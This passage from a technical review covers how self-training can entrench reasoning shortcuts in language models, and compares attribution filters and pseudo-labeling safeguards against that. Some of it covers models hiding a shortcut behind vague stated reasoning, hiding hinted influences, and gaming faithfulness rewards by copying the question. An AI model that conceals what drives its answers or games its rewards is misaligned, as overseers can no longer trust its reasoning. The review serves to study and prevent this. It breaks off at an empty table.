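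| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Final accuracy rose from about 30% with no explanations to 50–63% with the larger sets of explanations. The model may have needed to see a workable method before rewards could strengthen it. But this remedy relies on a stronger model, so it is weak evidence of what self-training could achieve alone.

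### Rewarding dependence directly

Yu and colleagues also added CIR or SR to the answer reward, with no outside explanations. Rewarding either one generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same. Because a model rewarded for SR might copy the question into its trace, they also used a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question before scoring, and scores still improved. On tasks the model could hardly ever solve, the extra rewards did not reliably raise accuracy, because they carry no information about how to solve the task.

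Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a less favorable result for CIR in *CRoS*. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on 500 problems of five other kinds. The untrained model solved 37.0%, and a model trained with answer rewards solved 41.8%. Adding CIR to the reward lowered the figure to 34.2%, while adding SR raised it to 43.8%. On the two trained puzzles, adding CIR lowered the score by only two points, so most of the damage appeared on unfamiliar problems, which may be why Yu and colleagues did not see it in their own experiments.

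*CRoS* argues that cutting a trace short also removes information, so a high score may show only that the model lacked facts it needed. It also reports that rewarding the score led models to write less informative traces, explore less and correct themselves less. The drop in self-correction is what one would expect if checking an answer lowers CIR.

*CRoS* instead shuffles the lines of the trace and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. Among traces that reach the right answer to a problem, the reward favors those for which shuffling reduces that likelihood most. The model trained this way solved 46.8% of the 500 unfamiliar problems, 25 more than with answer rewards alone. It also acknowledged hints in 34.0% of the cases where they had changed its answer, compared with 20.2% for the best of the other methods. However, a stated shortcut can depend on the order of its steps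 as much as a sound calculation does, and the experiments did not include such a shortcut.

### Selecting what to train on

Researchers can also use attribution to choose which traces, or which parts of them, a model imitates. Swaroop and colleagues scored the steps of traces for 1,000 questions and fine-tuned three models on altered traces with scores between 0.5 and 8. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the average score for Qwen3-8B was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for a version trained only on final answers. On GSM8K it was 1.33, compared with 0.58. They report no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K was 41%, compared with 50% for the version trained only on answers, and their margins of error don't explain a gap that large.

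The way Swaroop and colleagues selected traces is a concern because it favors following a bad step over recovering from it. They trained the model on text it had written after an irrelevant fact replaced one of its steps. They left out traces that scored below 0.5, and traces usually scored that low because the model had ignored the false step or corrected itself. They added the known correct answer to the higher-scoring traces, even though the false step had disrupted the reasoning before it, so some of the training traces are unsound by construction.

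Wang and colleagues used attribution more cautiously, keeping each trace intact but training only on the important segments. They compared this method with several alternatives on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, averaging accuracy over six math and science tests.

| Training on 817 problems | Taking the most likely token each time | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Randomly chosen segments | 45.1% | 50.8% |
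| Important segments | 46.9% | 51.7% |
| Traces with about 30% of the text deleted as unimportant | 43.9% | 49.2% |

Selecting by attribution worked better than selecting at random, but the gain shrank to less than a point when the model sampled its answers. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.4 points when it took the most likely token and 0.3 with sampling. Compared with training on full traces, outputs were 18% shorter when taking the most likely token and 7% shorter with sampling. Deleting text instead of leaving it in place gave worse results (last row). Removing segments that seem unimportant can break the connection between those that remain.

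Two of the three models in the main comparison trained on traces that came with the problem set, and the third trained on another model's traces. The results support training on influential segments in general, but because no model trained on its own traces, they don't show what happens when a model does so repeatedly.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, used self-generated traces. For each trace, they graphed which earlier steps each step logically needs, then measured the share of the model's dependence that fell outside this graph. They call this share unfaithfulness. In a test with Qwen3-30B, they told the model that an expert had endorsed its original answer and instructed it not to mention the endorsement. On MATH, the unfaithfulness of the final answer rose from 3.14% to 5.01%, as it should if the measure detects hidden influences.

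Their faithfulness-aware version of rejection fine-tuning adds a second term to the usual objective:

(1 − α) × log P(trace | all earlier steps) + α × log P(trace | only the steps in the graph).

The second term encourages the model to predict each step from the steps that support it. A joint version also deletes steps that do not lead to the answer. The experiment consisted of one round with Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

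| Training | Unfaithfulness on MATH | Accuracy on MATH | Unfaithfulness on Omni-MATH-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.26% | 75.7% | 22.05% |
| Standard rejection fine-tuning | 19.77% | 78.2% | 22.10% |
| Faithfulness-aware | 19.66% | 78.5% | 21.83% |
| Joint version | 18.25% | 78.8% | 20.85% |

On MATH, filtering for correct answers improved accuracy but made the model depend more on steps that its stated reasoning did not call for. The faithfulness-aware version reduced this dependence by only 0.11 points, much less than the standard errors of about 0.6. The joint version undid about 60% of the increase, though that difference is still less than two standard errors. Neither version lost accuracy, but both require a capable language model to draw the graphs.

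The method also assumes that every step follows from the problem and some set of earlier steps. The claim that 20 percent off means $20 off does not follow from anything in the shirt problem, so the graph cannot represent it properly. Across the models Liu and colleagues tested, unfaithfulness had no consistent relation to whether answers were right. This agrees with the table of four kinds of trace, in which dependence and soundness vary separately.

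### When the model scores its own traces

Most attribution filters use scores from the model being trained. Swaroop and colleagues used the same model to write the trace, rewrite the irrelevant fact in its own style, continue from there, and supply the probabilities. The model's existing habits therefore influence which traces the filter keeps.

Suppose a model that is unsure about percentages gives $80 a probability of 0.2 before it writes the two wrong steps and 0.9 afterward. The score is log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5, so the trace passes a threshold of 0.5. Fine-tuning on the trace makes the wrong steps more likely, and may also make the model more confident in the answer they lead to, which would raise the score in the next round. This is again confirmation bias, but the model's confidence now counts as evidence for a step instead of a label.

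The result changes if the model has already learned to use the shortcut without writing it down. If the model assigns $80 a probability of 0.85 before writing anything and 0.9 after writing the same trace, the trace scores only 0.06. The filter then discards the trace, but this does not stop the model from using the shortcut.

A fixed scorer prevents the first kind of feedback. *CRoS* uses a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the scores cannot drift as the model changes, but they still reflect whatever shortcuts the model started with. To avoid circularity, Jia and colleagues used an outside model to measure whether a trace contains enough information to determine the answer. This can show that the trace would lead another model to the answer, but finding out whether the original model's answer depended on the trace requires testing the original model.

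### Judging only correct traces

Attribution usually comes after a correct-answer filter, so developers often see scores only for traces that reached the right answer. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show that this can make a model seem more faithful than it is. They gave models arithmetic problems with several linked operations, changed one intermediate value, and checked whether the model's answer changed to the new correct one. If *A* is 1 when the answer changes properly and *C* is 1 when the answer to the original problem was right, then

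average *A* among right answers − average *A* among all answers = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1).

GLM-5.3 got 51.5% of 1,000 original problems right. It responded properly to the change on 58.1% of the problems it had got right, compared with 50.7% of all the problems, a gap of 7.4 points. It therefore responded properly on about 43% of the problems it had got wrong. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, although the first two could be due to chance.

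The gap arises partly because right answers come disproportionately from easy problems. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 43% of the gap for GLM-5.3, and Pan and Pan do not explain the rest. This could make the average attribution score a misleading measure of progress in self-training. As a model improves, its correct traces come to include harder problems, so the average could fall even if the reasoning on every problem stayed the same.

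Shortcuts can also distort the score because selecting right answers creates a negative association between using the trace and taking a shortcut, even if the two were unrelated among all the attempts. If a model can get a problem right only in these two ways, a right answer that did not come from the trace must have come from a shortcut. Pan and Pan derived this effect mathematically but could not test it in their main experiments, where they detected no use of shortcuts.

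The gap may be small on other tasks. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested twelve open reasoning models by having them continue from altered reasoning that supported a different answer. The models failed the combined test of consistency and dependence in 49.7% of cases, but failure had no significant relation to accuracy after allowing for differences between models and tasks. The paper also found that adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning could lower faithfulness without lowering accuracy. High accuracy is therefore not a good reason to skip the attribution test, and developers should also run it on wrong answers where possible.

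### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment appears to have planted a shortcut in a model and then run an attribution filter for several rounds. Swaroop et al. and Liu et al. each trained for one round without a planted shortcut. Jia et al. planted shortcuts but changed the training update instead of filtering traces.

Researchers could build a simple experiment on the shirt problem by fine-tuning a model until it used the shortcut on about 30% of discount problems and the sound method on the rest. One version of the model would write out the shortcut, and another would write a vague plan and then give the shortcut's answer. The prices would add up to $100 in most of the training problems.

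They would then run at least five rounds of self-training with each of four filters. The first would check only the answer. The second would also discard traces at random, to match the smaller training sets that attribution produces. The other two would check the answer and use attribution scores, one from the current model and the other from a frozen copy.

After each round, the researchers would test the model on problems where the prices do not add up to $100. A program could count how often the model uses the shortcut, because the shortcut gives a recognizable wrong answer on these problems, such as $100 for two $60 shirts. If the argument from the four kinds of trace is right, filtering by attribution should reduce the number of training traces that hide the shortcut but not the number that state it. The tests would show whether the model then stops using the shortcut or just starts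 stating it. The researchers could also count how many corrective examples it takes to make each model stop using the shortcut, since training can make a shortcut harder to remove without making it more common.

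## Safeguards that select or soften the labels

Attribution filters evaluate a trace by how the model uses it. Pseudo-labeling researchers have mostly tried to improve the labels instead. They soften labels so that wrong ones do less damage, or select among them so that fewer wrong ones reach training.

### Soft labels, mixup and a minimum of true labels

Arazo and colleagues started with soft labels, using the network's probabilities from one pass through the data as targets in the next. They added two terms to the loss because these targets give the network little guidance. The first favors putting most of the probability on one class, and the second discourages putting most pictures in the same class. The first term restores some of the pressure toward confident predictions that soft labels remove.

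These soft labels did not prevent confirmation bias. With 500 labeled images from CIFAR-10, the network misclassified 52.44% of held-out images. A network trained on 500 labeled images alone misclassified 43.64% of the test set, although it had stronger data augmentation.

The second safeguard, mixup, blends random pairs of pictures and blends their labels in the same proportion:

mixed picture = δ × picture 1 + (1 − δ) × picture 2

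mixed label = δ × label 1 + (1 − δ) × label 2

Here δ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose δ is 0.7, the first picture is a ship with the wrong label "plane", and the second is a frog with the right label. The target is then 0.7 for plane and 0.3 for frog, so training no longer rewards certainty in "plane". The wrong label still trains the network toward the wrong answer, but less strongly. Arazo and colleagues tracked the network's confidence in its wrong predictions during training and found that mixup lowered it.

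The third safeguard ensures that each batch contains enough true labels. With 500 labeled pictures, a random batch of 100 contains only about one, so Arazo and colleagues required at least 16 per batch, repeating the labeled pictures as often as necessary. The table gives error rates on held-out pictures. CIFAR-100 is a similar set with 100 classes.

| Safeguards | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
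|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels only | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
| Soft labels and labeled minimum | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| Soft labels and mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| All three | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, mixup accounted for most of the reduction in error, probably because a random batch already contained about nine labeled pictures. With 500 labels, mixup alone misclassified nearly a third of the pictures, and adding a minimum number of labeled pictures per batch cut that error by more than half. A minimum of 64 was too high, raising the error to 19.40% with 500 labels and doing worse than no minimum on CIFAR-100.

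The combination was also sensitive to the network and its settings. On a Wide ResNet, a different network, all three safeguards together left an error of 29.50% with 500 labels. Arazo and colleagues explain that this network fit the wrong pseudo-labels while failing to learn the labeled pictures properly. Adding 10% dropout, which randomly switches off 10% of the network's units during training, and varying the colors of the pictures reduced the error to 10.94%. With 30% dropout and no color changes, the error was 30.56%. A developer with few labels would have trouble finding the right setting.

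In reasoning, the closest equivalent of a soft label is a reward equal to the share of samples that agree with an answer, as in the basic model of Hwang and Hwang. Mixup has no obvious counterpart, because blending two reasoning traces does not produce a reasoning trace. The minimum of labeled examples corresponds to the problems with known answers that *TraPO* mixes into majority-label training. A correct-answer filter leaves the steps unchecked, so the counterpart there would be a supply of traces with verified steps. The human-written solutions that Yuan and colleagues kept in their training set come closest to this.

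### Confidence thresholds

A simpler safeguard discards any label the classifier is unsure of. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) set the cutoff at 95% confidence, then varied it on CIFAR-10 with 250 labeled pictures. The middle columns describe the labels at the end of training.

| Threshold | Labels kept | Kept labels that are wrong | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
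| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

A threshold helps, but it leaves many errors in place. In a well-calibrated classifier, fewer than 1% of the labels with more than 99% confidence would be wrong, and here 2.06% were. Compared with the run at 0.95, the run at 0.99 kept about 1.5 fewer wrong labels per 100 pictures and 4.5 fewer right ones, and its test error was no lower. (Each row comes from one run, so differences of a fifth of a point mean little.)

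How well the threshold works also depends on the rest of the method. When Sohn and colleagues trained on lightly altered pictures instead of heavily altered ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to chance.

Thresholds fail against confident errors because those errors pass at a high rate, just as a shortcut that always works passes a correct-answer filter. Suppose 90 of 100 labels are right and the threshold keeps 72 of the right ones. If the ten wrong labels are low-confidence guesses and only two pass, the wrong share falls from 10% to 2.7%. If they are ships that the classifier confidently labels as planes and nine pass, the wrong share rises to 11.1%. Training on those nine makes the classifier more confident about similar ships, so more of these errors pass in the next round.

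### Thresholds by class and by uncertainty

A single threshold also favors classes that the classifier finds easy, because pictures from harder classes seldom reach 95%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, gave each class its own threshold. They count how many unlabeled pictures the classifier confidently assigns to the class and divide by the count for the most common class. If this ratio is β,

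threshold for the class = 0.95 × β/(2 − β).

If the classifier labels 4,000 pictures as planes, the most common class, with more than 95% confidence, and 2,000 as ships, then β is 0.5 for ships and the confidence threshold for ships drops to about 0.32. More ship labels then enter training. But the label is still the class to which the classifier gives the highest probability, so a ship that it rates as more likely to be a plane is still not labelled a ship. The class correction based on running averages can change that label.

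With four labeled pictures per class, this change to FixMatch cut the error from 7.47% to 4.97% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.42% to 39.94% on CIFAR-100. Most of the benefit disappeared when labels were plentiful. A plain penalty for uneven class predictions, like the one Arazo and colleagues used, only reached an error of 7.16% on CIFAR-10, so more balanced predictions alone do not explain the gain. FlexMatch also learned much faster: after 200,000 training steps on CIFAR-10, it was 94.29% accurate, while FixMatch was 56.35% accurate and had not yet learned half of the classes well.

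On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the class thresholds raised the error from 3.81% to 8.19% with 40 labels and from 1.96% to 6.72% with 1,000. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause is that some digits are rarer than others in SVHN. The method can't distinguish a rare digit from one the classifier hasn't learned yet, because both have low counts. A rare digit's threshold therefore stays low even after the classifier has learned it, and wrong labels keep getting through.

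To address poor calibration, *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling* (Rizve et al., 2021) introduced uncertainty-aware pseudo-label selection (UPS), which keeps a label only if the prediction is both confident and stable. UPS measures stability by running the network several times with dropout and checking how much its prediction varies (*An Uncertainty-Aware Pseudo-Label Selection Framework using Regularized Conformal Prediction*, 2023). UPS also uses negative labels, which mark a class as wrong for a picture when its probability is reliably low. *Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) added the stability test to FixMatch, without the negative labels, and found better accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-10 with 40 labeled pictures.

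A stability test can catch an image that the network labels with 99% confidence in one run and 60% in the next. It will probably miss a ship that the network labels a plane in every run, because the runs share most of their weights and can make the same mistake.

### Errors at the start of training

A wrong pseudo-label does more harm early in training, when the classifier has learned the least that could counteract it. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) tested this in *Training from a Better Start Point*, using toy data in which two classes of points form interlocking crescents. They trained a small network with FlexMatch for 200 steps. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 true labels per class, but much less accurate with two. After the first 25 steps, training corrected few of the remaining errors.

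They then added better labels, obtained by clustering the points, for a short stretch of training. On average over 20 repetitions, the extra labels helped most at the very start and less the later they were added. This fits the idea that early errors become fixed. But the clustered labels were more accurate than the network's own mainly at the start, so they also offered less improvement later.

Results from FixMatch support the same conclusion. Across runs that used the same 40 labeled pictures and differed only in random seed, the final error ranged from 5.46% to 13.32%. Another test used one labeled picture per class. Median accuracy was 78% with the most typical examples, but accuracy stayed at chance with the least typical ones.

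Hwang and Hwang prove that, with majority labels and weak exploration, the most common initial answer usually wins, which is another reason to correct errors early. But training can still fail after a good start, as it did for Shafayat and colleagues, whose models improved for hundreds of steps before they collapsed.

### Ignoring weak majorities

For majority labels, the counterpart of a confidence threshold is a minimum level of agreement. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that GRPO gives the most weight to the labels with the least support. If a share *f* of the traces match the majority answer, each of them gets a weight of

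√((1 − *f*)/*f*).

This is 0.5 when 80% of the traces agree and 3 when only 10% do.

Selective-complementary reinforcement learning (SCRL) accepts the most common answer only if at least 37.5% of the samples give it and it leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Like UPS, it also uses negative labels, marking an answer wrong if fewer than 12.5% of the samples give it and the model was more uncertain than average while writing those traces. An accepted answer gets a reward equal to its share of the samples, and an answer marked wrong gets its share minus 0.125. A small additional term penalizes uncertain traces.

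In the ten-sample example, one trace gives the right answer, $96, two give $100, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. Ordinary majority labels give the $100 traces a weight of +2.0. SCRL accepts no answer as correct here. If it marks four of the eight one-off answers as wrong, those four traces get −1.2 and the other six get +0.8, ignoring the small uncertainty term. The six get a positive weight because GRPO compares each reward with the group average. The $100 answer still becomes more likely, but by much less than with majority labels. The $96 trace gets the same +0.8 if it was confident enough not to be labeled negative.

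If five of ten answers are $100 and three are $96, SCRL accepts $100. Giving a reward of 0.5 instead of 1 makes little difference because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The weights are still about +1.0 for $100 and −1.0 for $96, the same as without the safeguard.

Yan and colleagues tested parts of the method separately on Qwen2.5-3B, with 32 samples per problem. AMC is another set of contest problems.

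| Method | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.9% | 23.2% |
| Ordinary majority labels (TTRL) | 2.6% | 39.4% |
| SCRL | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| SCRL, always accepting the majority | 3.9% | 41.8% |
| SCRL without negative labels | 1.2% | 37.7% |

Rejecting weak majorities helped on the harder contest, where answers vary widely, but made no real difference on the easier one. The negative labels contributed more. They were almost always correct during training on AMC, but this is easy to achieve because a rare answer to a hard problem is usually wrong. The total improvement over TTRL on AIME 2025 was fewer than two of the 30 problems.

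Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% accuracy on five tests with SCRL, compared with 41.6% with TTRL. About 5.4 points of the 7.7-point difference came from Minerva, a set of physics-based problems on which the TTRL run broke down. The smaller model scored 29.5% on Minerva with SCRL, below its 31.6% with TTRL. Its answers varied so much, partly because it wrote the same quantity in different forms, that SCRL often found no majority to accept, which left the model too little to learn from.

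### Sampling variation and wrong majorities

In their work on the reliability of majority votes, Wang and colleagues separate two reasons why a label can be wrong. The answer that the model would give most often over unlimited samples may be wrong. Or that answer may be right, but a limited sample happens to favor another. For problems with two possible answers, let *B* be 1 if the model's long-run majority is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *V* be the chance that the sampled majority differs from the long-run one. Then

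chance of a wrong label = (1 − *B*)*V* + *B*(1 − *V*).

If a model is right 60% of the time, *V* is also the chance of a wrong label, about 25% with 11 samples and 5% with 65. If it is right 40% of the time, *V* is the same, but extra samples make a wrong label more likely. Sampling variation therefore helps when the long-run majority is wrong, because the label is right only if the sample's majority differs from the long-run one. If the model is right 40% of the time on a fifth of the problems and 60% of the time on the rest, 35% of labels are wrong with 11 samples and 23% with 65, and adding more samples cannot bring the figure below 20%.

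Since nobody can generally identify a wrong long-run majority without outside supervision, Wang and colleagues designed their method, PC-Dr.DPO, to limit the damage from sampling variation. It trains with DPO on pairs in which one trace matches the chosen answer and the other does not. Within each problem, it weights the pairs in proportion to

ν^(1/β), where β = 2 × the share of samples that agree.

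Here ν is the probability, relative to the previous round's model, that the current model ranks the pair as the label does. If 90% of the samples agree, two pairs with ν = 0.6 and ν = 0.4 get 56% and 44% of the weight. If only 20% agree, they get 73% and 27%. When the majority is weak, the update therefore relies more on pairs that the model already ranks as the label does, which limits how far it can move the model.

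PC-Dr.DPO beat the best of three earlier methods in 18 of 30 combinations of model and test, tied it in four, and did worse in six. In the other two, every method collapsed. On Qwen2.5-3B, making β constant lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500. The AMC drop is surprisingly large, given that the choice of β can matter only in the later steps of a round, after the model has changed. Each round starts by comparing the model with an identical copy, so every ν starts at 0.5 and all the weights start equal.

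PC-Dr.DPO also guards against forgetting. When all the samples for a problem agree, it stores those traces, and if a later vote favors a different answer, it trains on the stored traces instead. This raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%, but it would also preserve a mistake that all the samples shared.

Wang and colleagues show that almost none of Qwen2.5-1.5B's majority answers were correct as it trained on AIME 2025. Agreement among its samples, which the method uses to measure how reliable a label is, still rose toward 100%, while the model's accuracy fell to zero.

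### When the error is a shared shortcut

Thresholds, stability tests and agreement all filter labels by signs of doubt. Random errors tend to show these signs, but a shared shortcut shows few because it produces the same answer every time. Suppose the shirt shortcut makes a model's majority answer wrong on 30 of 100 problems, with strong agreement among its samples. The majority is right on the other 70, but agreement is weak on 30 of those because the calculations are hard. Discarding weak majorities removes those 30 right labels and none of the wrong ones, so the wrong share rises from 30% to 43%. Soft labels and mixup would slow the shortcut's growth but not reverse it.

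Of these safeguards, only the labeled minimum adds information that can contradict a shortcut, and many labels may be needed. In the earlier example with majority labels, the filter kept all of the shortcut traces (60% of the total) and 35% of the sound ones. If a fraction *s* of the problems is replaced with ones that have known answers and on which the shortcut always fails, the shortcut's pass rate becomes 1 − *s*. The sound method's pass rate becomes 0.35 + 0.35*s*, because it succeeds on 70% of the new problems. The shortcut becomes less common only if *s* is above 48%, so the 16% that worked for Arazo and colleagues would not be enough here.

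However, the known answers need not stay at that level. With *s* at 60%, the shortcut's share falls from 60% to 35% in three rounds. Below 41%, the majority answer on the revealing problems is correct, so the model's own votes would then select against the shortcut. This is another reason to use scarce labels early, provided they are for problems on which the shortcut fails.

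## Safeguards that keep the labeler independent of the learner

Known answers can remove a shortcut because they do not come from the model that uses it. Where known answers are scarce, developers can look for another labeler, even an imperfect one, whose errors differ from the learner's. For example, the earlier model uses the shirt shortcut in 60% of its traces. On a set of problems where the shortcut fails half the time, a labeler might always be right where the shortcut works. Where the shortcut fails, the labeler might be right on a fraction *h* of the problems and give the shortcut's answer on the rest. For the model's own majority vote, *h* is zero. The shortcut's pass rate is 1 − 0.5*h* and the sound method's is 0.35 + 0.35*h*, so the shortcut becomes rarer if *h* is above about 76%.

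Drawing more samples from the learner does not make the labeler independent of it, because extra samples cannot correct a wrong majority, as Wang and colleagues showed.

### Another view of the same problem

The oldest remedy is co-training, which Blum and Mitchell (1998) introduced in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*. They trained two classifiers to identify the home pages of university courses, one using only the words on a page and the other using only the words in links pointing to it. In each round, each classifier labeled the pages it was most confident about, and both then trained on the enlarged set. Starting from 12 labeled pages, co-training cut the error of the combined classifier from 11.1% to 5.0%. The page classifier's error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%.

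The analysis of co-training assumes that either of the two views of an example is enough to determine its class and that, within each class, the views are independent. One classifier's mistakes then act as random noise in the other's training labels, and random noise is the easiest kind to average out.

Checking whether two labelers agree catches fewer errors when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two labelers each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and a developer keeps only the questions on which they agree. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so 5.9% of the kept labels are wrong. If half of each labeler's mistakes come from a shared misconception and the rest are independent, 13.5% of the kept labels are wrong. If they share all their mistakes, 20% are wrong, the same as with one labeler.

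In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a model solve both an original math problem and a rephrased version with the same answer. They used the majority answer to each version as the label for reasoning traces on the other, so a mistake caused by one version's wording didn't count toward the label used to judge it.

Wording affects answers. When Chua and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo ten paraphrases of each question, the entropy of its answers averaged 1.01 bits, about that of an even split between two answers. But rewording a question keeps the quantities that its answer depends on. If two $60 shirts became two $60 concert tickets, the shortcut would still give $100. The current model also produces both labels, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge leaves the labels partly tied to that model.

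### A teacher that lags behind

Their second version changes the labeler instead of the problem. It adapts the averaged teacher that Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) proposed for image classifiers in *Mean Teachers Are Better Role Models*. The teacher is a second copy of the network. It does not learn from the data directly, and after each training step its weights move slightly toward the student's:

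new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student

If the teacher's weights are an exponential moving average of the student's, with a decay rate α of 0.99, the teacher takes 69 steps to move halfway toward a lasting change in the student. Brief fluctuations in the student mostly average out. With 250 labeled house numbers from SVHN, training on an averaged teacher's targets gave an error of 4.35%, compared with 9.69% when the network supplied its own targets. With 1,000 labels, the errors were closer, at 3.95% and 4.95%.

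The teacher is only partly independent because it consists entirely of the student's past weights. It starts with any errors the student had at the start, and eventually acquires any later errors that persist in the student.

The delay still helps prevent collapse. In *Co-rewarding*, the teacher's majority answer labels the student's traces, and the teacher changes quickly at first and more slowly later. If the student begins to answer every problem with the same template, it earns little reward until the teacher does the same. The extreme case is a teacher that never changes, as when Shafayat and colleagues took labels from the original model before training.

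Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the MATH problems with both versions and with a combination of the two.

| Source of labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Majority answer | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Majority answer to the rephrased problem | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| Majority answer of the slow teacher | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |
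| Both | 81.4% | 91.0% | 54.1% | 13.3% |
| Known answers | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |

Every version beat ordinary majority labels on three tests and lost to them on AIME, the hardest, although a difference of 2.5 points there is less than one problem. The GSM8K scores are somewhat suspect, because an 8-billion-parameter model should not struggle this much with grade-school problems. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.3% for the same model before any training. The rise from 27.8% therefore probably reflects the prompt or the answer format more than better reasoning, and the same may be true of some of the differences between methods on GSM8K.

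### Separate heads and fresh starts

Pseudo-labeling researchers have also tried to cut the feedback from learner to labeler within a single network. In *Debiased Self-Training* (2022), Baixu Chen, Junguang Jiang and colleagues gave an image classifier two output layers, or heads, on top of shared features. One head learns only from true labels and produces the pseudo-labels. The other learns only from the pseudo-labels, and the developer discards it after training. A wrong pseudo-label therefore cannot directly adjust the head that produced it.

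It can still change the shared features. To limit this, a third head learns to fit the true labels while misclassifying as many unlabeled pictures as possible, and training adjusts the features so that such a head misclassifies fewer of them. The paper reports an average improvement of 18.9% over FixMatch on 13 tasks. Nobody seems to have tried separate heads on reasoning traces, where the same output layer produces every step.

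A simpler safeguard is to reset the model to its initial weights before each round of pseudo-labeling, as Cascante-Bonilla, Tan and colleagues (2021) did with an image classifier in *Curriculum Labeling*. They credit this with much of the method's success. The reset erases whatever the network learned from wrong labels in earlier rounds, but the previous round's network produced the new labels, so its errors can persist in the training data.

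When researchers trained Llama on news articles it had generated, restarts slowed the political drift but did not stop it.

### Measuring how far a model rewards itself

A second model can disagree with the learner in ways that a delayed copy of the learner cannot. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) first defined three measures of what goes wrong without a second model, then built a system that uses one.

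The first is reward noise, the average difference between the reward a trace receives and the reward an answer key would give. Suppose the right answer for the two $60 shirts is $96. Of ten traces, three answer $96, five take the shortcut and answer $100, and two give different wrong answers. With majority labels, the three right traces wrongly get 0 and the five shortcut traces wrongly get 1, so the noise is 0.8. If each trace instead earns the share of samples that agree with it, the right traces get 0.3, the shortcut traces get 0.5, and the other two get 0.1 each, so the noise falls to 0.48.

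The second measure is self-feedback:

self-feedback = 1 − average |reward used − reward from the model's own samples|

It equals 1 whenever the learner's own votes set the reward, as with ordinary majority labels. Tan and colleagues calculate it separately for problems where the majority answer is right and where it is wrong, because feedback does harm only when the majority is wrong.

The third measure compares under-reward, which is reward that right traces fail to get, with over-reward, which is reward that wrong traces should not get:

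skew = (under-reward / over-reward) − (share right / share wrong)

The last ratio is what the first would be if errors affected right and wrong traces equally often. A negative skew means that the errors favor wrong traces. In the ten-sample example, under-reward is 0.3 and over-reward is 0.5, so the skew is 0.6 − 0.43, or +0.17. The positive sign is odd, since training pushes the model toward $100. It shows that the measure is hard to interpret for a single problem. Suppose this problem makes up 30% of a batch and the model gets the other 70% right in 80% of its traces. Overall, 65% of traces are then right, so the comparison ratio is 1.86. Under-reward and over-reward still come only from the problems with wrong labels, so the first ratio stays at 0.6. The skew is then −1.26, which means the errors strongly favor wrong answers.

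Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic, corrupting correct rewards in controlled ways to vary the three quantities separately. More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and high levels of noise made training collapse. The lower final accuracy is evidence against Rad and colleagues' claim that noise changes only the speed of training as long as the checker is better than chance, unless those runs would have caught up with more steps.

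With the amount of noise fixed, rewarding wrong traces did more harm than withholding reward from right ones. Both errors weaken the push toward right answers, but rewarding a wrong trace also adds a push toward something else. Rad and colleagues found the same imbalance when their checker accepted wrong programs. Stronger self-feedback helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

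### Two models vote

One remedy is reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER). Two models each sample eight traces per problem, the same total as one model sampling sixteen. The label is the most common answer among the sixteen traces. Each model then trains on a different part of the problem set, which keeps the two from becoming alike. At the end, the researchers merge the two models' weights into one model.

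Suppose the first model gives $100 five times in ten and $96 three times, while the second gives $96 six times and $100 twice. Together, $96 gets 45% of the votes and $100 gets 35%, so the label is right although the first model alone would have got it wrong. RLER then mixes this verdict with the vote shares:

reward = (1 − α) × vote share + α × (1 if the answer is the label, otherwise 0)

Here α is the ensemble's confidence in the label. If α is 0.45, each trace that answers $96 gets a reward of about 0.70, and each trace that answers $100 gets about 0.19. RLER also trains on fewer of the traces that give the majority answer when confidence is low.

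Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems and averaged its scores over six sets of competition problems.

| Source of reward | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
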